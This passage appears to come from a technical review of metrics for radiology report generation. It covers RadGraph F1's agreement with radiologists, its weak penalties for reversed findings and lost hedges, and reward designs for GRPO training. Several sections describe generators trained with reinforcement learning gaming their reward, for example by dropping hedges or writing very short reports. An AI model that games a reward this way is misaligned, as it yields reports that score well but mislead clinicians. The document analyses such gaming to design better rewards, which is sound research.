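The best-known human evidence on RadGraph F1 comes from the team that introduced its averaged version. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) describes how six board-certified radiologists rated reports for 50 studies drawn at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set. Each study had the original report and four candidates, which were real reports by other radiologists. The team retrieved the candidates from the training set because they scored highest against the original on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity or RadGraph F1. The comparison used only the impression section.

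The radiologists saw the candidates in random order and did not know which score had selected which. They counted errors of six types, and counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier image that the reference does not make
- an omitted comparison that describes a change

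Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the first analysis of these ratings, from 2022, the tau between RadGraph F1 and the radiologists' judgement was 0.463 for all errors and 0.459 for significant errors. If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.463 means that the report with fewer errors had the higher score in about 73% of pairs.

A score that gives more weight to serious errors should agree better with the count of significant errors than with the count of all errors. RadGraph F1 agreed equally well with both. This is only weak evidence that it fails to weight errors by severity, because reports with many errors tend to have many significant ones too.

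BERTScore was slightly ahead in that analysis, at 0.500 and 0.496. The study appeared in *Patterns* in August 2023, and in their review of the field, Tran and colleagues name RadGraph F1 as the single score that agreed best with radiologists. The ranking of the two scores is probably unreliable. The 2022 analysis gave RadGraph F1 a 95% confidence interval of 0.460 to 0.465, which is implausibly narrow for 50 studies. When Baharoon and colleagues reanalysed the ratings separately for each group of 50 candidates, RadGraph F1's tau with significant errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.64, and the interval around the lowest value ran from 0.19 to 0.61.

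Assessments of the published study also differ in tone. Health Imaging's *New scoring systems help grade the accuracy of AI-generated radiology reports* quotes the team's claim that RadGraph F1 and the composite score RadCliQ correlate better with radiologists than earlier scores. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* calls the existing scores "good but not great" and says that those tested did not reliably identify clinical errors, including significant ones.

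The error counts are more informative about false findings. Reports selected by RadGraph F1 contained 0.427 false findings on average, compared with 0.477 for BERTScore and 0.807 for BLEU. For significant false findings, the averages were 0.300, 0.363 and 0.607. Selecting reports by RadGraph F1 instead of BLEU therefore reduced significant false findings by about half and insignificant ones by a little over a third. Even so, about 70% of the false findings in the RadGraph-selected reports were significant, compared with 75% in the BLEU-selected ones.

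The team used RadGraph F1 to search more than 185,000 reports for the best match to each reference, and the selected reports still had about three significant false findings for every ten reports. In one example, the reference described low lung volumes and atelectasis at both lung bases. The report chosen with RadGraph F1 mentioned the low volumes but not the atelectasis, while the one chosen with BERTScore mentioned both.

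### Why these ratings cannot settle the question

None of the six error types is a reversal. If a candidate report has "effusion" where the reference has "no effusion", a radiologist would presumably count a false finding, just as if the reference had not mentioned effusion. If the candidate has "no effusion" where the reference reports one, the radiologist would presumably count an omission, just as if the candidate had not mentioned effusion. The ratings therefore cannot show whether RadGraph F1 penalises a reversal by the right amount relative to an invented or omitted finding.

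The list has no category for errors in hedging. A radiologist who saw "pneumonia" in place of "possible pneumonia" could have counted this as a false finding, a wrong severity or no error. Raters may have chosen differently, and their error counts for the same report often varied.

A score could also handle a rare but dangerous error as badly as possible and still have a respectable tau, because tau measures agreement across all the reports. A ranking of 200 reports contains 19,900 pairs, and any one report is in 199 of them. If a score put a report with a reversed pneumothorax finding at the top when it belonged at the bottom, tau would fall by at most 0.02, which is less than the gap between RadGraph F1 and BERTScore.

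The candidates were also much better than the reports generators wrote at the time. On the averaged version, reports selected with RadGraph F1 scored 0.677, while the best of five generators scored 0.110. Yu and colleagues warn that their ratings may not represent generated reports that differ greatly from the reference. This limitation matters for a reward because an invented finding lowers the score less when the rest of the report is poor.

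### One reversed phrase under four scores

The documentation for RadEval, the software package by Xu and colleagues, gives an example in which the two reports differ only in negation. The reference is "No pleural effusion" and the generated report is "Pleural effusion".

| Score | Result for the reversed phrase | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.893 | 1 is best |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.50, down from 1.0 | 0 to 1 |
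| RadCliQ | about 1.7 worse | a distance, so lower is better |
| CRIMSON | −0.333 | above −1, up to 1 |

The four scores use different scales, so their numbers can't be compared directly. RadGraph F1 loses half its range. CRIMSON, which weights errors by clinical severity, falls from 1 to −0.333, or two-thirds of its range. The loss of 1.7 on RadCliQ can't be expressed as a fraction of its range because RadCliQ measures a distance with no fixed upper limit. This is also a single example, chosen by the makers of the software.

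Xu and colleagues' conclusion that BERTScore would push a generator trained with GRPO towards the reversed phrase is too general. GRPO compares samples within a group, so a correct copy, which scores 1.0, would get a higher advantage than the reversed phrase, which scores 0.893. The reversed phrase becomes more likely only if the group's average is below 0.893, for example because the other samples are correct paraphrases with lower scores. The same applies to RadGraph F1 at lower scores. In a group that averages 0.35, a reversed phrase that scores 0.50 gets a positive advantage.

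The example also makes RadGraph F1 look stricter than it is in training, because the phrase is the entire report. In a normal report with 29 entities, the same reversal lowers the score by 0.034 instead of 0.50. CRIMSON does not count normal findings, so its score would still be −0.333. That score would also depend on the disease. By CRIMSON's published formula, an invented finding classed as urgent gives −0.5.

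### Ratings of reports that generators wrote

Xu and colleagues also released expert ratings of candidate reports from three working generators, CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and the model released with CheXpert Plus, which avoids one weakness of the earlier study. Board-certified radiologists marked errors in three candidates for each of 208 studies, 148 with findings sections and 60 with impressions. They used the six earlier error types and a seventh for inarticulate or ungrammatical reports. Xu and colleagues say that evaluation should cover the calibration of uncertainty, but their error types include neither lost hedges nor reversals.

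They calculated tau between each score and the number of significant errors across all 624 candidates. A negative tau is good, because a higher score should go with fewer errors.

| Score | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 | −0.246 to −0.122 |
| RadCliQ | −0.107 | −0.160 to −0.052 |
| BERTScore | −0.027 | −0.085 to 0.032 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.011 | −0.068 to 0.048 |
| BLEU | 0.034 | −0.020 to 0.086 |
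| CheXbert | 0.074 | 0.012 to 0.137 |

RadGraph F1 had almost no relation to the number of significant errors. Bias against the metric probably doesn't explain this, since Delbrouck, who led the work on the RadGraph reward, is one of the paper's two lead authors. The analysis pools long findings sections and short impressions from three collections, which may explain part of the result, because a longer report has more room for errors whatever its score.

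A second analysis avoids that problem by comparing only the three candidates for the same study. It is also the human evidence closest to GRPO's setting, since GRPO compares reports for the same image. GREEN again came first with −0.195, followed by BERTScore with −0.160 and BLEU with −0.153. Xu and colleagues list only the top three scores, and RadGraph F1 is not among them, so it agreed with the radiologists less than BLEU, which cannot recognise a negation.

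For significant false findings, such as an invented pneumothorax, even the three best scores, which did not include RadGraph F1, had intervals that included zero. RadGraph F1's low penalty for additions to a poor report would explain some insensitivity here. But GREEN, which is not built on F1 over entities, did not do reliably better, so there may be too few ratings. The results for omissions were much clearer. CheXbert reached −0.503 and SRR-BERT, a classifier with 55 labels, reached −0.512. A fixed list of diseases seems well suited to checking whether a report left one out.

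### Ranking generators and training them

There are good reasons to use RadGraph F1 for ranking generators. It penalises a reversed finding, which BLEU and BERTScore barely do, and it covers more than CheXbert's 14 labels. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard that uses RadGraph F1 as one of eight scores, includes a sample case of a woman in her seventies with abdominal pain whose doctor asks about free air. Free air in the abdomen can be a sign of a perforated bowel. None of the 14 labels covers it, but RadGraph can mark it as present, absent or uncertain.

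Ranking also relies on averages over many reports, so a lucky choice of adjective in one report has little effect. If better generators make fewer errors of every kind, the average can rank them correctly even though it weights the errors badly. The 2022 analysis offers some support for this, since RadGraph F1 and BLEU ranked all five generators above a baseline that returned a random report, while BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not. *ReXrank* lists RadGraph F1 beside other scores. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, an evaluation of a model called RadVLM, also combines it with BERTScore and CheXbert similarity, because fluent text can earn a high similarity score while misstating how certain a finding is.

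Averaging over many reports does not make up for a small penalty on each reversal, though. Suppose one generator reverses a finding in 2% of its reports and another in 10%. At 0.034 per reversal, their average scores differ by less than 0.003. If scores vary between reports with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two generators' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference on the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR test reports is about 0.004. The leaderboard would probably not show which generator is more dangerous, unless the more dangerous one also made more errors of other kinds.

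Ranking generators by RadGraph F1 works when they have not been optimised for it, because they then have no particular reason to do well on that score and badly on everything else. Reinforcement learning removes this condition by favouring reports that score well, however they do so. In the 2022 experiment, the scores rose while hedges disappeared, and a ranking by RadGraph F1 would have placed that generator above the one that still hedged. In the experiment by Gundersen and colleagues, RadGraph F1 rose slightly while the other measures fell.

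The severity test also matters more in training, because an uncertain generator has to trade one error against another. If missing a finding is $k$ times as harmful as inventing it, a report should mention the finding when its probability exceeds

$$p = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

A doctor who considers a missed pneumothorax nine times as harmful as a false alarm ($k = 9$) would want it reported at any probability above 10%. For aortic calcification in an old patient, $k$ might be 1 or less, which puts the threshold at 50% or higher. RadGraph F1 sets the threshold at half the current score for every finding. At a score of 0.35, the threshold is 17.5%, which corresponds to $k = 4.7$ for both the pneumothorax and the calcification. At a score of 0.8, it is 40%, which corresponds to $k = 1.5$. As the generator improves, the reward penalizes a missed pneumothorax less and less relative to an invented one,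 even though the disease is just as serious.

Speed is the strongest practical argument for using RadGraph F1 as a reward anyway. RadEval's documentation lists about 2,200 milliseconds per report for GREEN and 161 for RadCliQ, which includes RadGraph F1. If one machine scored the reports one by one, a training step like that of Gundersen and colleagues, with 512 prompts and eight reports for each, would take about two and a half hours to score with GREEN and 11 minutes with RadCliQ. A faster score allows far more training, but more training on RadGraph F1 only makes the generator follow the same threshold more closely.

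## Ways to make the reward respect negation and uncertainty

RadGraph F1 penalizes every label confusion equally, gives every word the same weight, and doesn't penalize self-contradiction. Small changes to the formula could fix each of these problems separately, but researchers have more often added other scores to the reward or replaced word matching altogether.

### Different costs for different label confusions

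In the simple score, an observation that occurs in both reports earns 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they differ. A cost table could instead set a separate credit for each pair of labels:

| | Generated: present | Generated: uncertain | Generated: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: present** | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| **Reference: uncertain** | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| **Reference: absent** | −3 | 0 | 1 |

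The score is still twice the total credit divided by the number of entities in the two reports. The table is a proposal with illustrative numbers, and no published training run appears to have used one like it. The closest published reward is fact_ENTNLI, which gives no credit for contradicted statements but doesn't subtract any for them.

The table changes the ranking of candidate reports. Each reference below has 29 entities, and each generated report matches it except where stated:

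| Reference | Generated report | Simple score | With the cost table |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no pneumothorax" | correct denial, three harmless synonyms elsewhere | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| "no pneumothorax" | "pneumothorax" | 0.966 | 0.862 |
| "possible pneumonia" | "pneumonia" | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| "possible pneumonia" | no mention | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| "possible pneumonia" | "no pneumonia" | 0.966 | 0.931 |

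Reversing whether a pneumothorax is present now lowers the reward as much as using four synonyms does, so the report that correctly denies the pneumothorax gets the higher reward. When the radiologist suspected pneumonia, denying it now receives the largest penalty of the three errors.

The larger penalty would also make the training signal clearer. In the earlier example where vocabulary varied between samples, a report with a reversed finding scored higher than a correct one in about 36% of pairs, and the table reduces this to about 8%. The table has no effect when the reports in a GRPO group differ only in the reversal, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

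The table also increases the penalty for the extractor's mistakes, since a wrongly swapped label now counts as four words instead of one. It also penalizes errors in wordy denials more heavily. "No overt pulmonary edema" contains two absent observations, so the penalty for reversing it would be twice that for reversing "no pneumothorax". Applying the penalty once per finding would solve this, but the program would then have to use the "modify" relations to work out that "overt" belongs to "edema".

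### How much a hedge should earn

With the credits in the table, a statement raises the expected score if its expected credit exceeds half the current score. This is the earlier break-even rule with credit in place of match probability. In the earlier example, radiologists assert pneumonia in 45% of reports, hedge in 30%, deny it in 15% and don't mention it in 10%. The expected credit is 0.525 for "possible pneumonia", 0.15 for "pneumonia" and −1.5 for "no pneumonia". The assertion was the best choice under the simple score, but the hedge is best with these credits. At a current score of 0.35, the threshold is 0.175, so asserting pneumonia is slightly worse than not mentioning it.

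Suppose radiologists always mention a finding and never hedge about it. At a score of 0.35, the wording with the highest expected score then depends on how likely the finding is to be present:

- above 86%, assert it
- from 35% to 86%, hedge
- from 21% to 35%, leave it out
- below 21%, deny it

These thresholds are fairly sensible, but they depend on "possible" earning no credit when the radiologist denied the finding. If it earns 0.5 instead, a hedge gets at least half credit whatever the radiologist wrote about the finding. Hedging then scores higher than calling the finding present or absent at any probability between 12.5% and 87.5%. A generator could ignore the image and still gain by writing "possible" before any finding that more than 35% of references mention. Too much credit for hedging about a finding that is present also encourages excessive hedging. If a hedge earned 0.9 for a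 present finding and still earned 0 for an absent one, the generator would do best to hedge until it was 97% sure.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by separating confidence from wording. The generator gives a numerical confidence $\hat p$ for the whole report or for each sentence, and a logarithmic scoring rule supplies the reward. For a sentence with correctness $f$ (1 if correct, 0 if not), the standard form of the rule is

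$$f \ln \hat p + (1-f)\ln(1-\hat p)$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. For sentences that are right 70% of the time, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 0.7, −0.69 for stating 0.5 and −1.39 for stating 0.99. Label matching doesn't encourage accurate confidence, because it favours the most likely label even when it is only slightly more likely than the others. But the method is designed only to calibrate confidence, not to improve the report, and it still needs a reliable judgement of whether each sentence is correct.

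*UR$^{2}$-MLLM* (2026) trains a model to mark the image regions about which the radiologist was uncertain, then to write reports with hedges, and finally applies GRPO. One part of the GRPO reward checks whether the regions cited in the report match the uncertain ones. This links a hedge to a place in the image, which a RadGraph label does not do.

### Removing credit for contradictions

A cost table on its own gives the generator a stronger incentive to contradict itself. Suppose the reference says "no pleural effusion" and the report states both "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". If exact matches count first and the leftover entity scores 0, the report scores 0.8. A single guess now scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the generator would have to be more than 90% confident before a single statement had a higher expected score than a contradiction, up from 60% under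 the simple score.

The remedy is to give no credit for an observation that a report both asserts and denies. The contradictory pair then adds two unmatched entities, so leaving the finding out always scores higher. This too is only a proposal, and in practice it must avoid penalising valid statements such as "small right effusion, no left effusion". To do so, the program would have to compare locations as well as words, which the extractor's links do not always allow.

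*RadHiera* (2025) uses a related consistency reward, which is 1 if every condition reported as present in the impression is also reported as present in the findings, and 0 otherwise. This discourages diagnoses that the findings do not support. However, an impression that reports no condition as present always earns the full reward, so "No acute disease" scores 1 even after findings that describe a pneumothorax. The reward also does not penalize contradictions within a section.

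### Weights for dangerous findings

The score could give "pneumothorax" more weight than "small". If "pneumothorax" has a weight of 5 and the other 28 entities each have a weight of 1, reversing whether pneumothorax is present lowers the score by 0.152, while replacing "small" with "tiny" lowers it by 0.030.

But weighting does not change how probable a finding must be for mentioning it to raise the expected score. The weight multiplies the gain from a match and the loss from a mismatch equally, so the break-even probability is still half the current score. To get a generator to report a pneumothorax on weaker evidence, the reward has to penalize a missed pneumothorax more than an invented one. The standard $F_\beta$ score does this by treating recall as $\beta$ times as important as precision. Its break-even probability is $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, which at a score of 0.35 is 0.07 for $\beta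 = 2$, compared with 0.175 for ordinary F1.

*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts this trade-off with a control parameter that users can change after training. But a single setting for the whole report would apply the same trade-off to a pneumothorax and a calcified aorta, so the setting would have to vary by finding.

No RadGraph reward seems to have used weights based on clinical danger. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* weights the conditions in its CheXbert reward by rarity instead. Rarity is a poor substitute for danger because a rare condition may be harmless and a common one urgent.

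### Separate scores for denials and hedges

Another proposal is to compute F1 separately for each label and average the results, so that the few uncertain findings are not outweighed by the many anatomy words. Suppose a reference has 13 anatomy entities, 11 present observations, 4 absent ones and 1 uncertain one. Changing the uncertain observation to present would lower the average of the four scores by 0.26, compared with 0.034 under the simple score.

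That penalty for losing a hedge is too large. Reversing a denial in the same report, and so inventing a pneumothorax, would lower the average by only 0.047, less than a fifth as much. The reward would also depend heavily on OBS-U, the label that the extractor gets wrong most often. Many reports also contain no hedge, which leaves the uncertain score undefined (0/0).

Separate scores for each label are more useful for monitoring. Computing them takes little extra work because the extractor already produces the labels. In 2022, a breakdown by label revealed the missing hedges.

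### Adding other scores to the reward

Adding a CheXbert term to the reward is the easiest way to increase the penalty for reversing a finding. If the reference reports three conditions as present and the generated report adds a false pneumothorax, CheXbert F1 falls from 1 to 0.857, about four times the drop in RadGraph F1. When the CheXbert F1 counts only conditions reported as present, denying a condition scores the same as not mentioning it, so adding stock denials doesn't raise the score. But if this version counts uncertain findings as not present, it treats "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" the same.

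RaTEScore helps mainly by recognising synonyms, so a model gains less by copying the radiologist's words. Xu and colleagues note that it also gives more weight to diagnostically important entities. BERTScore adds very little, since a phrase whose meaning has been reversed still scores 0.893, even with no surrounding text.

A sum can still favour the wrong report. The table compares the same two candidates for "no pneumothorax" as before, now with a 50-word reference that reports three other conditions as present:

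| Score | Correct denial, three synonyms | False pneumothorax, otherwise copied |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 (simple) | 0.897 | 0.966 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Sum of these two | 1.897 | 1.823 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.841 | 0.948 |
| Sum of all three | 2.738 | 2.771 |

The CheXbert term ranks the correct report higher, but adding BLEU-4 ranks the false one higher again. Each score that depends on wording rewards the same copied words again, while the reversed finding may count heavily in only one term. Composites do prevent some kinds of reward hacking. For example, Gundersen and colleagues got very short reports with RadGraph F1 alone, but not with RadCliQ.

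Lu and colleagues tried training on a clinical reward first and adding a wording reward later. Training only on an F1 for diagnoses gave a clinical F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Mixing in BLEU-2 from the start gave 0.510 and 0.081, while adding it later gave 0.516 and 0.097. They conclude that a mixed reward forces a trade of accuracy for style, but the evidence is weak because mixing the rewards from the start lowered clinical F1 by only 0.004 to 0.006 compared with the other two methods.

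*Beyond N-grams*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues, uses the opposite order. Its reward starts with wording and medical terms, then shifts weight to a language model that compares each report with the reference and penalises contradictions. The weight on wording and terms falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. This schedule gave a RaTEScore of 0.544 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.525 for fixed equal weights.

However, the medical-term part includes a bonus for every listed keyword in the generated report, whether or not the keyword is in the reference. If "pneumothorax" is on the list, falsely asserting it earns the same bonus as correctly denying it. The bonus is capped and its influence shrinks as training goes on, so this problem is greatest early in training.

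A veto would avoid trade-offs altogether by setting the reward to zero for any report with a reversed finding. But if every sampled report for an image contained one, all the rewards would be zero and GRPO would get no training signal from that image.

### RadSEM: matching statements instead of words

*RadSEM* compares whole statements. GPT-5 rewrites the findings section of each report as short sentences with one finding each, then pairs compatible sentences that describe the same finding. "Effusion" and "no effusion" cannot form a pair because they cannot both be true. Fixed code computes the score from the pairs and the leftover sentences, so GPT-5 never grades a report as a whole.

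Suppose a reference has five abnormal and five normal statements, and the generated report matches it except for one error. The published formula gives these scores:

| Error | Score |
|---|---|
| Lost hedge ("possible" left out) | 0.990 |
| Invented left pneumothorax that the reference denies | 0.907 |
| Left pneumothorax not mentioned | 0.900 |
| Left pneumothorax denied | 0.891 |

The calculation assumes that the lost hedge halves the credit for its pair. The resulting score ranks these errors far better than RadGraph F1 does, and the lost hedge lowers it about a tenth as much as the false denial. But denying a real pneumothorax lowers the score only slightly more than omitting it, because a ban on matching contradictory statements removes credit without adding a penalty, and the unsupported denial counts only as a statement of a normal finding, which has little weight.

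It is also unclear whether "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" count as incompatible. *RadSEM* lists hedging among the cases that implementations may handle differently.

*RadSEM* does not report how well its score agrees with radiologists' ratings, and argues that such ratings are informative but not sufficient. Its main test uses 2,448 real reports, each in five versions that range from a harmless paraphrase to a reversal of every statement. RadSEM put all five versions in the right order for 81.9% of the reports, compared with 22.4% for RaTEScore, the next best. For 65% of the reports, BLEU-1 put the last two versions in the wrong order, scoring the full reversal above the version that only turned abnormal findings into normal ones.

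A second test used 599 of Zhao and colleagues' pairs, each with a synonymous and a reversed rewrite. RadSEM scored the synonymous rewrite higher in 99.7% of pairs, GREEN in 98.0% and RaTEScore in 62.4%.

Neither test included RadGraph F1. The five-version test also suits RadSEM unusually well, because its edits change the same kind of single-finding sentence that RadSEM scores, and GPT-5 both wrote and scored the final test reports.

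Matching sentences does not help with negation unless the matching rule checks for contradictions. In *SDR*, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026) convert each sentence into a vector with a general-purpose language model and reward a generator when the two reports' vectors are close. One version uses only the worst-matched sentence, which they suggest can penalise contradictory observations. But if "effusion" and "no effusion" have similar vectors, this version would miss the reversal whenever another sentence matched worse. It raised average RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.202 to 0.219, but that gain does not show whether reversals became rarer.

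### CRIMSON: weighting errors by severity

CRIMSON, the severity-weighted score by Baharoon and colleagues, uses GPT-5.2 to identify errors. The weight of a finding depends partly on the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray. Findings that need action have a weight of 1 or 0.5, findings that need no action have a weight of 0.25, and expected or benign findings have a weight of 0. A generated report that calls everything normal scores 0 if the reference report contains any finding with a weight above 0, and 1 otherwise.

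Suppose the reference reports a tension pneumothorax (weight 1) and a moderate effusion (weight 0.5). Under CRIMSON, a generated report that misses only the effusion scores 0.67, and one that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.33. A report that includes both but calls the pneumothorax possible scores 0.78 if the error in certainty counts as significant. A report that includes the effusion but denies the pneumothorax scores 0.33, as if it had not mentioned the pneumothorax, because CRIMSON ignores normal statements. Ignoring them removes the reward for routine denials, but also any extra penalty for false reassurance.

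Because of CRIMSON's severity weights, a generator trained on it would need slightly more evidence to report a tension pneumothorax than a harmless finding, the opposite of what most doctors would want. If an urgent finding would be the only abnormality in the report, including it raises the score from 0 to 1 when it is real and lowers the score from 1 to −0.5 when it is not. Reporting it therefore raises the expected score only if its probability is above 60%. The threshold is 57% for a finding that needs action but is not urgent, and 55% for one that needs no action.

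CRIMSON agrees well with radiologists. On the ReXVal ratings, its Kendall's tau with the number of significant errors ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the four groups of candidate reports and was higher than RadGraph F1's in every group. GREEN did about as well, at 0.62 to 0.70. CRIMSON also passed all 30 of its own team's test cases, while GREEN passed 10. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated a further 100 comparisons, and CRIMSON agreed with them more closely than the other scores tested did.

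### Speed and reliability during training

Using language-model scores as rewards takes a lot of computation. A training run like Gundersen and colleagues' has to score about 1.2 million reports. Even if the rewritten references were stored and reused, RadSEM would need about 2.5 million GPT-5 requests, one to rewrite each generated report and one to match it with the reference. GREEN runs on a local model, but at the speed Xu and colleagues list for it, one machine scoring the reports one at a time would take a month.

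Another problem is that CRIMSON can give the same pair of reports different scores on different runs, so Baharoon and colleagues averaged five runs when comparing it with the ReXVal ratings. Averaging five runs in training would take five times as much computation for scoring. Without averaging, GRPO could magnify a random difference in score between two nearly identical reports into a large update.

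Baharoon and colleagues also trained a smaller model, based on MedGemma, to reproduce CRIMSON's judgements locally. Its severity categories matched those of the three radiologists in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with 75% to 82% for GPT-5.2. Its training reports came from retrieval and from edits by a language model, rather than from models that generate reports from images. It could therefore be less reliable on the unusual text that a generator produces while being trained to increase its reward.

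An option that takes less compute is to train on fast scores and keep a slow one as an independent check. *CARE-X* (2026) did this with CRIMSON, which was never part of its reward. The trained generator had the highest CRIMSON score of the systems compared on all four benchmarks, and *CARE-X* presents this as confirmation that reinforcement learning improved clinical quality. But it gives no CRIMSON score for the generator before reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether the reward made the generator better.
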